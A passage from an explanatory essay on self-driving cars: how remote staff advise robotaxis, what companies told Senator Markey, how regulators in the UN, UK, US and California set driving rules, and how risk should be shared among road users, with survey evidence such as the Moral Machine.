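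The car usually sends the request for remote help. Aurora (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might request help. Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a car that meets unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops safely and sends staff a proposed plan. Waymo's cars also send requests in some situations they could confidently handle alone, because the company regards a second opinion as an extra safeguard. Passengers in a Tesla Robotaxi can also request help.

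Software then assigns the request to a staff member. At Waymo, the agent must have passed a certification test for that type of request. Waymo's agents do not watch particular cars, and return to a shared pool once they have answered. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only on request. Their screens show what the car's sensors detect and the car's planned actions. Motional's staff can use the cameras and sensors that face the road but not those in the cabin.

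Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean. In others, the agent approves the car's plan or suggests a path around an obstacle. For example, a Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's agents answer in seconds on average, and the car continues to make its own decisions while it waits. Waymo also reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

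When advice arrives, the car can follow it, wait before acting on it or reject it. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck should find a safe manoeuvre itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, lets staff approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but its software must still check that each one is safe.

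All seven companies assured the senator that their software would not act on dangerous advice. This assurance is most convincing for physical hazards, since a car that detects a cyclist in its path can stop regardless of the agent's advice. When the software requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, it has much less information to check the answer against. In Austin, for instance, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after an agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

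Waymo argues in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its service does not rely on remote drivers. A remote driver would have to react to every hazard through a delayed video feed, while an agent who gives advice can leave the braking to the car. But advice can still determine what the car does if the car would wait after one answer from the agent and go after another.

Of the seven, only Tesla also lets its staff drive the car, as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also nudge it forwards or backwards a short distance. Tesla says this lets staff move a stuck car promptly, without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a traffic lane on a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the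 steering held at fixed angles. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's policy on when to request help had serious consequences on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped abruptly at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them.

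Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car might also ask remote staff for confirmation before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

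As an invented example, suppose 20 agents are qualified to answer a question and each answer takes 15 seconds. They can handle 80 requests a minute, so 60 a minute causes little delay. If a power cut raises the number to 120 a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes unless cars ahead of it in the queue resolve their own questions. Meanwhile, each stopped car may block others that then need help too.

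Asking remote staff for confirmation is cautious and usually causes only a short delay when one car meets a broken light, but it works poorly when hundreds of cars face the same problem together. Waymo needed either enough staff for a citywide power cut or a rule for what its cars should do when staff were slow to answer. Stopping in a junction was a bad fallback, even if the car was in little danger.

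The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have needed to free one car before another could move. A system that treats every car as independent makes this hard, because an agent handling one request may not know which car is at the front of the jam.

Waymo's account is useful evidence because the company admits that its own policy contributed to the gridlock, though it mainly blames the scale of the power cut and the number of dark lights. That may well be true, but Waymo did not publish how many cars had stopped, for how long, or how many requests were waiting. It says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many crossings went badly. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* reports that hundreds of cars stalled and that they blocked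 emergency vehicles.

As the power cut went on, Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It also began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo's passengers had no say in this change to how assertively the cars drive, whereas a Tesla owner can choose a more assertive profile from a menu. Passengers may prefer to leave the choice to Waymo, since few of them could judge how decisive a car should be at a dark junction.

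The change is probably an improvement, but if cars request fewer confirmations, agents will catch fewer of the cars' mistakes. The four-way-stop rule is also wrong at junctions where police are directing traffic, as they were in San Francisco that day. Waymo's later recall over officers' hand signals suggests that its cars could not always handle such junctions alone. Waymo could reduce this risk by keeping the confirmation request where the car detects an officer or is unsure whether one is present.

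### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey sent his questions in February 2026, and his office later published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). His staff found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company sets its own. The table combines these findings with details from the companies' letters. Delay is the time information takes to travel one way between the car and the remote staff.

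| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Whether staff can move the vehicle directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
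| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad | Only with the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

The most important missing number is how often remote staff help. Markey asked the companies for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None gave either figure. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Aurora replied only that the frequency varies.

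Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on staff time per ride. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,800 hours of staff time a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride, so agents could not have watched every ride from start to finish. But if a typical answer took ten seconds, they had time for up to ten answers per ride, so these figures don't show whether the cars need help rarely or often.

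The companies reasonably argue that a raw count could mislead. May Mobility points out that the industry has no standard way of counting sessions. A cautious car might send more requests than a reckless one, and a company could lower its count by making its cars send fewer requests, even if they drove no better. These are good reasons to publish the count with an explanation, but weaker reasons to withhold the share of sessions that changed a vehicle's plan, which is closer to what the public needs to know.

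Waymo went further and argued that the number of requests is not important for understanding how its system performs. This is hard to accept, because a surge in requests had left its cars blocking junctions two months earlier. Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile had fallen significantly, but gave no figures.

Motional says that about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but it does not show that the total number of sessions has fallen. The share could fall without any drop in the total if the cars now request help more often for other reasons.

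Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo withheld the information, and Tesla's published reply omits the question. Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice. That does not answer the question, because bad advice can contribute to a crash even when the software does the driving.

Markey's staff focused on Waymo's use of workers abroad. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The other companies employ only people in the United States and require an American licence, apart from a few Motional staff who cannot get one because of a disability. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in American road rules, tests them and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

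Local knowledge could help agents recognise, for example, what an American school bus's lights mean. But the wrong answer in Austin came from an agent in Michigan, so moving the work to the United States would not have prevented it. Requiring agents to pass a test on the exact questions they will answer seems more useful than requiring a general licence. Waymo already has such tests but has not published the results.

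When remote staff advise a car, the time they take to answer makes the advice out of date far more than their distance from the car does. At 25 mph, a car travels only about 1.1 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds that a message takes to or from the Philippines, but it could travel 56 metres if the agent needs five seconds to study the scene and answer. The car therefore has to check the scene again before following the advice. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The delay matters more for Tesla's direct control, and Tesla did not disclose how long its delay is.

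Working conditions could also affect the quality of the answers. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake. Measuring handling time could encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly, though speed matters when a car may be blocking traffic. The companies did not publish error rates, which would show whether any of these arrangements works better.

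Waymo paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance in 2025. The audit included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company followed an industry guide to good practice. This is better evidence than Waymo's own assurances that its procedures exist and that staff follow them. It is weaker evidence that the procedures are strict enough, because the industry wrote the guide, with Aurora leading the effort.

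After the inquiry, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). He was also working on legislation to regulate it.

Remote staff can influence cars long after they answer a request. Motional told Markey that it can use plans its staff have reviewed as training data, both to reduce the need for help and to share what one car has learned with the fleet. An agent who approves a lane change around a badly parked van may affect how other cars pass parked vans months later. A mistake that nobody notices could also spread from one car to many.

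## How do regulators shape driving behaviour?

Senator Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance, and American law has almost no rules on how a driverless car should drive. The company decides how its cars drive, and the federal regulator can object once the results look dangerous. In Europe, authorities must approve a car model before it can be sold, and they apply fixed numerical requirements to one type of automated driving. The United Kingdom is setting up a third system, in which companies must prove that their cars meet a general safety standard.

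### Minimum gaps

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed driving rules. It covers automated lane keeping systems on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. These are Level 3 systems, so a person must be ready to take over on request. The regulation does not cover robotaxis in cities. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it, which do not include the United States.

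A manufacturer has to apply for approval of each type of vehicle. A technical service tests the car and inspects the company's safety analysis, and a national authority then grants or refuses approval.

Up to 60 km/h, the car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front, equal to its speed multiplied by a time gap. The time gap rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the minimum distance is 26.7 metres. Buses and lorries must leave 40 metres at that speed. Above 60 km/h, the car must follow the minimum distances in the traffic law of the country it is driving in.

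The UN minimum takes away some of the freedom that Mobileye's formula, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, leaves to a company. At 60 km/h, and with the same assumptions as before about the car in front, the formula gives a safe distance of about 49 metres for a car that reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and about 19 metres for one that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6. The UN minimum allows the 49-metre gap, but a company that preferred 19 metres would have to lengthen its gap.

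The regulation also affects the choice of sensors. If a car detects nobody behind it before changing lanes to overtake, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from the limit of its rear sensors' range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The car must not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. By the regulation's figures, a car travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h needs a rear sensor range of about 81 metres, and a car with a shorter range has to stay in its lane. If regulators had assumed that other drivers obey the limit, about 43 metres would have been enough.

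Some of the figures are undemanding. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second. Pedestrians in the research that IEEE reviewed walked faster than that on average. Above 60 km/h, the car need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. This may be acceptable on a motorway, where pedestrians are rare, but would be a poor rule for a city taxi.

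### The careful driver in numbers

No list of distances can cover every crash, so the regulation also has a general rule that the car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex contains two models of a "competent and careful human driver" for deciding which crashes count as preventable. The car should avoid any crash that the model driver could have avoided.

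In the first model, the driver can only brake. When another car drifts towards the driver's lane, the driver perceives a risk only once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. The table shows each step after that and how far the driver's car would travel during it if the car started at 60 km/h and had to stop completely.

| Step | Model's figure | Distance from 60 km/h |
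|---|---|---|
| Judge the risk | 0.4 seconds | 6.7 m |
| Begin to brake | 0.75 seconds | 12.5 m |
| Reach full braking | 0.6 seconds | 9.5 m |
| Brake to a stop | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 13.6 m |

The model driver needs about 42 metres to stop. If a stationary car appeared 38 metres ahead, the model driver would hit it at about 29 km/h, so the crash would count as unpreventable. An automated car that began braking half a second sooner would stop in 34 metres and avoid it. The United Nations regulation states that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. It also requires the car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid, a stricter test. But the annex gives inspectors figures only for the human driver, and a manufacturer whose car matched them would have a strong argument that it had done enough.

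The model driver is better than many real drivers. According to the annex, the figures reflect attentive drivers with driver assistance, and few people brake at three-quarters of a g within two seconds of noticing a problem. If regulators had instead modelled a typical driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone, many more crashes would have counted as unpreventable.

The second model driver anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk. A driver who slows early can avoid some crashes that a driver who waits cannot, so the two models may give different results for whether a crash was preventable, although each is meant to represent a competent and careful driver. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study in the European Commission's research repository, the regulation applies the models to three types of motorway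 event: a car cutting in, a car ahead moving out of the lane, and a car ahead braking suddenly.

For cars that cut in at a lower speed, the regulation also contains a formula. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time left before impact is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 40, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. With a braking rate of 4 instead of 6, the limit would be about 5.8 metres. So if a car cuts in 5 metres ahead and the automated car hits it, the manufacturer has broken the rule only because regulators chose the higher rate.

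Driver assistance comes under a separate UN regulation, No. 171, which has less strict requirements for the software. It recognises that the system might not fully comply with every country's traffic rules. In the version published by EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate for this", and the driver remains responsible. The regulators relied on the driver's supervision even though the same text warns that drivers supervise less as a system gets better.

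### A standard to prove

To pass the self-driving test in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging this. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars. The Act doesn't specify following distances or reaction times, so companies can choose their own gaps and braking rates if they can defend the result. If they can't, the state can refuse or withdraw authorisation.

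In 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The older arrangements continue in the meantime. In May 2026, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described approval under Regulation 157 and a list of self-driving vehicles created under an earlier Act.

The UN is also moving towards general standards. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles completed a draft regulation for automated driving as a whole, including in cities, and sent it for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Authorities also audit how the company manages safety, and the company must monitor its cars on the road and report what it finds. Regulation 157 took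 effect seven months after it was adopted on 24 June 2020, so on the same timetable the new rules would not apply before early 2027. The June agenda also included further amendments to Regulation 157, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs of the working party's session.

Rules that California approved in 2026 require a company seeking a permit to submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations, as California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The company must also complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

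Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. A car that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could plausibly still have a true crash rate as high as one every 17,000 miles (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). That is nearly three times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for 16- and 17-year-olds. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on the safety case, which the company writes. They can test its argument only if they know enough to notice what it leaves out.

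### What a recall decides

No American authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers self-certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but contain no rules for how an ADS should drive. NHTSA influences driving mainly through its powers over defects. Companies must remedy the safety defects they report, and NHTSA can also open its own investigation and ultimately order a recall.

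In practice, the company may make every decision in a recall, though the recall puts those decisions on the public record. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the company's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June 2026 and decided a week later to recall its freeway-capable cars. Waymo described the defect, designed the remedy and installed it on cars that it owned, so there were no outside owners to notify. The filing gives no target for how rarely a car may enter a construction zone. When Waymo reported its flooding defect that spring, NHTSA sent a letter acknowledging the notice and asking Waymo to check the details against its own records.

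NHTSA has more influence when it disagrees with a company. Tesla removed its rolling-stop feature after discussions with the agency. NHTSA can also check whether a remedy worked. Claims Journal reports that it began doing this in November 2026 with Waymo's software fix for stopped school buses. But these powers work best against a fault that has already appeared on the road. If a company prefers shorter gaps than its rivals, NHTSA would have to show that they create an unreasonable risk, and it has no required gap to compare them with.

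After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate whether the company's safeguards were adequate. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. Its guidance listed 12 elements that a voluntary report should cover, including operating limits and what the car does after a crash.

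NHTSA was right that a compulsory report is of limited use if nobody knows how to judge it. But regulators learn to judge reports partly by reading them, and voluntary reports are unlikely to dwell on a company's weaknesses. Waiting for developers to agree also gave the companies that NHTSA regulates some control over when stricter rules would arrive. The agency promised to reconsider the recommendation once understanding had improved, and California's safety-case requirement suggests that at least one regulator thinks it has improved.

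### California closes its freeways to Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to companies that test or run driverless cars, so it can change where a fleet drives without first proving a defect. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applied to the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

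The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department relied on three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and on the attempt to pass a police roadblock on Interstate 280. A spokesperson stressed that these incidents happened after restrictions and corrective actions were already in place following similar ones in May, so the DMV was responding to the failure of those measures as well as to the new incidents.

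The state acted quickly. The two incidents more likely happened on 9 and 10 November than on 5 and 6 November, the dates Potter gives in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED places them in the week of the order, and Waymo's recall notice, as Rivers reports it, lists three entries on 9 November. If the later dates are right, the ban came a day after the roadblock. Waymo filed its federal recall eight days after the ban. The order did not become public until 17 November, so for almost a week passengers and road workers did not know that the state considered the cars an imminent hazard.

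Waymo replied that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, to "evaluate our performance" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The pause makes sense because cars in different states can share the same software fault. For the same reason, "isolated" is a poor description. Three cars entered the same closure, and any other car in the fleet might well have done so too. The recall notice lists 11 closed-lane events in under six weeks.

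The DMV stopped Waymo from driving on freeways, except for tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, and left the company to work out how to fix the software. Those tests give Waymo a way to collect evidence. Potter reports that before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not announced a timeline. The reported conditions do not include an acceptable failure rate, so Waymo will have to propose a standard of reliability for the DMV to accept or reject.

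The DMV has used this power more broadly before. In 2023 it suspended all driverless operations by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car struck a woman whom a hit-and-run driver had already hit. According to InsideEVs, the department cited "an unreasonable risk to public safety" and said Cruise had not initially disclosed all its video of the crash. The 2026 order is much more closely tailored to the problem, because Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

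A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates the passenger service. In August 2026, its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, both of which the DMV had already approved. Three months later, the DMV narrowed Waymo's operating limits again. A permit suits software that changes every few weeks better than approval of a finished design does, because officials can adjust a permit as evidence arrives.

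California's new rules also set some fixed requirements. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to do so, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can cite the company for its cars' traffic violations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes another rule, which bars commercial vehicles from local roads with limits of 25 mph or less unless they are travelling to the roads they are designed to drive on.

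### Better than which driver?

Waymo and the DMV both compare the cars with human drivers, but in different ways. Waymo compares its fleet's record with the average record of human drivers, and Potter reports its claims of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury. The DMV looked at one situation, in which a careful driver would see the cones and stay out, and found the cars' behaviour there unacceptable, however safe other people's journeys were.

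A lower average injury rate can hide a higher risk to some groups. In an invented example, human drivers injure 10 people in cars and 1 road worker over a certain distance, while automated cars injure 4 people in cars and 3 road workers over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 11 to 7, but road workers are three times as likely to be hurt. The automated cars are clearly better on average, but not good enough when compared with how a careful driver would behave near roadworks. A regulator could defend allowing them while the company fixes the problem, because four fewer injuries matter a great deal, but it would be deciding that road workers should bear the extra risk in the meantime.

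The two aims in the UK Act differ on whether fewer injuries in some situations can offset more in others. The aim that roads should be safer overall permits this. The comparison with careful and competent drivers could rule it out if ministers apply it to each type of situation, but would rule out much less if they apply it only to total crashes. The safety principles therefore have to specify how finely to divide driving into types of situation, because that determines whose injuries can offset whose. Few laws address such exchanges directly, though Germany's has a rule for unavoidable harm.

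A human standard can also be too strict. An automated car might prevent hundreds of crashes that careful drivers would have had, but occasionally block a junction that any of them would have cleared. If a regulator required the car to match human performance in every situation, it would keep the car off the road and those crashes would still happen. It seems better to hold cars to the careful driver's level wherever a failure could seriously injure someone, and to accept worse performance where a failure would mostly cause delay.

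### Fixed numbers or a general standard

Fixed numbers in regulations are easy to check, and they prevent companies from competing by shortening their safety margins. They also put the trade-off between safety and traffic flow in a public document, where people who never ride in the cars can object to it. Otherwise, a company that shortened the gaps its cars leave to save its passengers time would be making that trade-off for other road users too.

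But numbers go out of date, and regulators can write them only for situations they have thought of. Regulation 157 originally allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, and a version allowing 130 km/h took effect two years later. It applies to some of the simplest roads and still needs dozens of pages of figures. Even this regulation uses general language for situations no official would have thought to put a number on, such as a patrol car weaving across a freeway. It requires the car to obey local traffic rules and respond to emergency and enforcement vehicles. An earlier version, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, required the car to drive at least as well as a careful human driver wherever the text gave no figure.

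A general standard covers new situations and lets companies take advantage of what machines do better than people. A car that reacts in a fifth of a second may safely follow another at a distance that would be reckless for a human driver. The drawback is that the company chooses the numbers, often in private. Smaller companies may also struggle to predict what an official will accept.

Numerical rules seem most useful where strangers must predict one another, as with following distances, or where an emergency crew needs to know how soon the road will be clear. General standards suit the many kinds of rare event, provided that someone outside the company examines the evidence before the cars carry passengers. Regulators could also require companies to publish the main figures they choose, such as the gap a car keeps at 60 km/h and the pedestrian speed it allows for. Engineers would still decide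 the design, and outsiders could see when one company's margins were much smaller than everyone else's.

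## Who should choose how risk is shared between people?

Even if every company published the gaps its cars keep, someone would still have to decide how much room to leave each road user. Suppose an automated car passes between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. Moving 20 centimetres towards the lorry makes the cyclist safer and the passenger slightly less safe. Almost every pass is harmless in either position, but a large fleet may make a billion of them. In an invented example, a billion passes down the middle of the space kill 10 cyclists and 10 passengers, while a billion passes nearer the lorry kill 5 cyclists and 13 passengers. Driving nearer the lorry saves two lives overall, but three more passengers die.

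In this example, an engineer chooses a position in the lane without ever choosing between a particular cyclist and a particular passenger, and the consequences appear only in the accident figures. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) makes this argument. The trolley is the runaway tram of the philosophers' puzzle, which will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The bull bar is a metal frame that protects the front of a car and makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. Regulators could see that bull bars moved risk from the people inside a car to the people outside it without studying any single crash.

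Google has patented software that would make such choices. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent in which a car on a freeway, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other, moves away from the truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone having asked either group. Another Google patent lists example penalties for a car deciding whether to change lanes, including 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for being hit by an oncoming vehicle and 10 for losing its camera's current view. When these are multiplied by the patent's example probabilities, a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance of losing the view. These numbers are only illustrations,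 and a patent doesn't show how any car drives. But any planner with explicit risk weights needs similar numbers, and at present the manufacturer usually chooses them.

### A knob for the passenger

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores letting the passenger choose how risk is shared. The imagined control has three settings for crashes in which someone is bound to die. In altruistic mode the car always saves people outside it, in egoistic mode it always saves its passengers, and in impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths.

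Because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, the knob can also be set anywhere between the extremes. The passenger's life gets a weight x and the life of a person outside gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the path with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and driving straight on has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. With x at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, though with equal weights it would swerve. With x at 0.9, the car would accept a 10 per cent risk to the passenger only if the pedestrian's risk were above 90 per cent.

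The case for the knob is partly legal. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life, and did not create the danger, may be able to plead necessity. A programmer is not in danger and chooses in advance, so Contissa and colleagues doubt that this defence would cover software written to kill several pedestrians rather than one passenger. They think it might cover a passenger who set the knob, because the passenger's own life is at stake. The passenger might still owe compensation, and would presumably pay more for insurance in egoistic mode.

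This legal argument is weaker than it looks because necessity normally requires a present danger, and someone who turns a knob before leaving home faces none. Their position is closer to the programmer's than to that of a driver with half a second to react. Giving passengers more choice also lets them set the risk for pedestrians and others who have no knob of their own.

### Why selfish settings would spread

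Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued against personal settings, using the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. In this invented example, a selfish setting lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but raises the risk to others by 3 in a million. The table shows your own risk, in deaths per million people per year.

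| | Others choose impartial | Others choose selfish |
|---|---|---|
| You choose impartial | 4 | 7 |
| You choose selfish | 3 | 6 |

You are safer with the selfish setting whatever other people choose. Your risk is 3 instead of 4 if they choose the impartial setting, and 6 instead of 7 if they choose the selfish one. Everyone has the same reason to choose it, so everyone ends up with a risk of 6 when they could all have had 4. No owner can lower their own risk by switching to impartial alone, but a mandatory impartial setting brings everyone back to 4. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in people's own interest, even though it may sometimes sacrifice them.

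The argument depends on selfish settings adding more risk for other people than they remove for their owners. If the 1 and the 3 were reversed, everyone would be safer in selfish cars. The argument also assumes that people face similar risks inside and outside cars. Someone who walks everywhere faces the added risk from selfish settings and gets none of the protection. I think this unfairness is the best reason for a common rule, since it would remain even if every car owner were happy with the knob.

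*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and defends a third option, which is to have no such setting. A company can leave out any instruction about whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, but the system it builds must still position the car somewhere between the cyclist and the lorry.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

If the same rule is to apply to everyone, the public has an obvious claim to a say in it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, run between June and November 2015. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but in another only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

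People were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that protected its passengers. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was also below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

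The surveys are good evidence that people can approve of a rule without wanting to live under it, but not of how many sales a law would prevent. Almost none of the participants had ever ridden in an automated car, and they had to imagine their own certain death. The warning about lost sales also applies more to privately owned cars than to robotaxis, whose passengers probably care more about the fare and the wait than about such a rule.

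People may be less selfish about small risks. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of an automated car between two other road users and let them slide it left or right. The middle position made a collision least likely. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a crash so that fewer people would die if one happened. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the automated car. In a follow-up, 92 per cent correctly answered that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result.

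The shifts were modest. Changing from equal numbers of passengers to five against one moved the car by roughly six to nine of the 99 possible positions. The sample is also less representative than it sounds, because Krügel and Uhl (2022) report in the preprint that they counted only those of the 4,104 participants who answered two control questions correctly.

A more serious problem arises with cyclists. Participants gave a lone cyclist slightly more room than a lone driver, but moved the car closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the other vehicle grew. Participants were told that any collision would kill everyone involved. On a real road, seat belts and a steel body help protect the people in a car, while a cyclist has no such protection. A company that copied these answers into its software would make its cars drive closer to cyclists because of an assumption made to simplify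 a survey.

The Moral Machine website collected many more opinions about much stranger cases. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas, each with two pictures of a car whose brakes had failed, and chose who should die. The dilemmas varied nine factors: the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to hit them. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

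The strongest preferences in the Moral Machine experiment were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, so a single global rule based on these answers would overrule many people. The site's visitors were also volunteers, disproportionately young, male and educated, and they had to choose a victim. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most chose it. The Moral Machine therefore shows which differences people notice when forced to choose, which is a weak basis for programming a car to act on those differences.

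### Germany's rules

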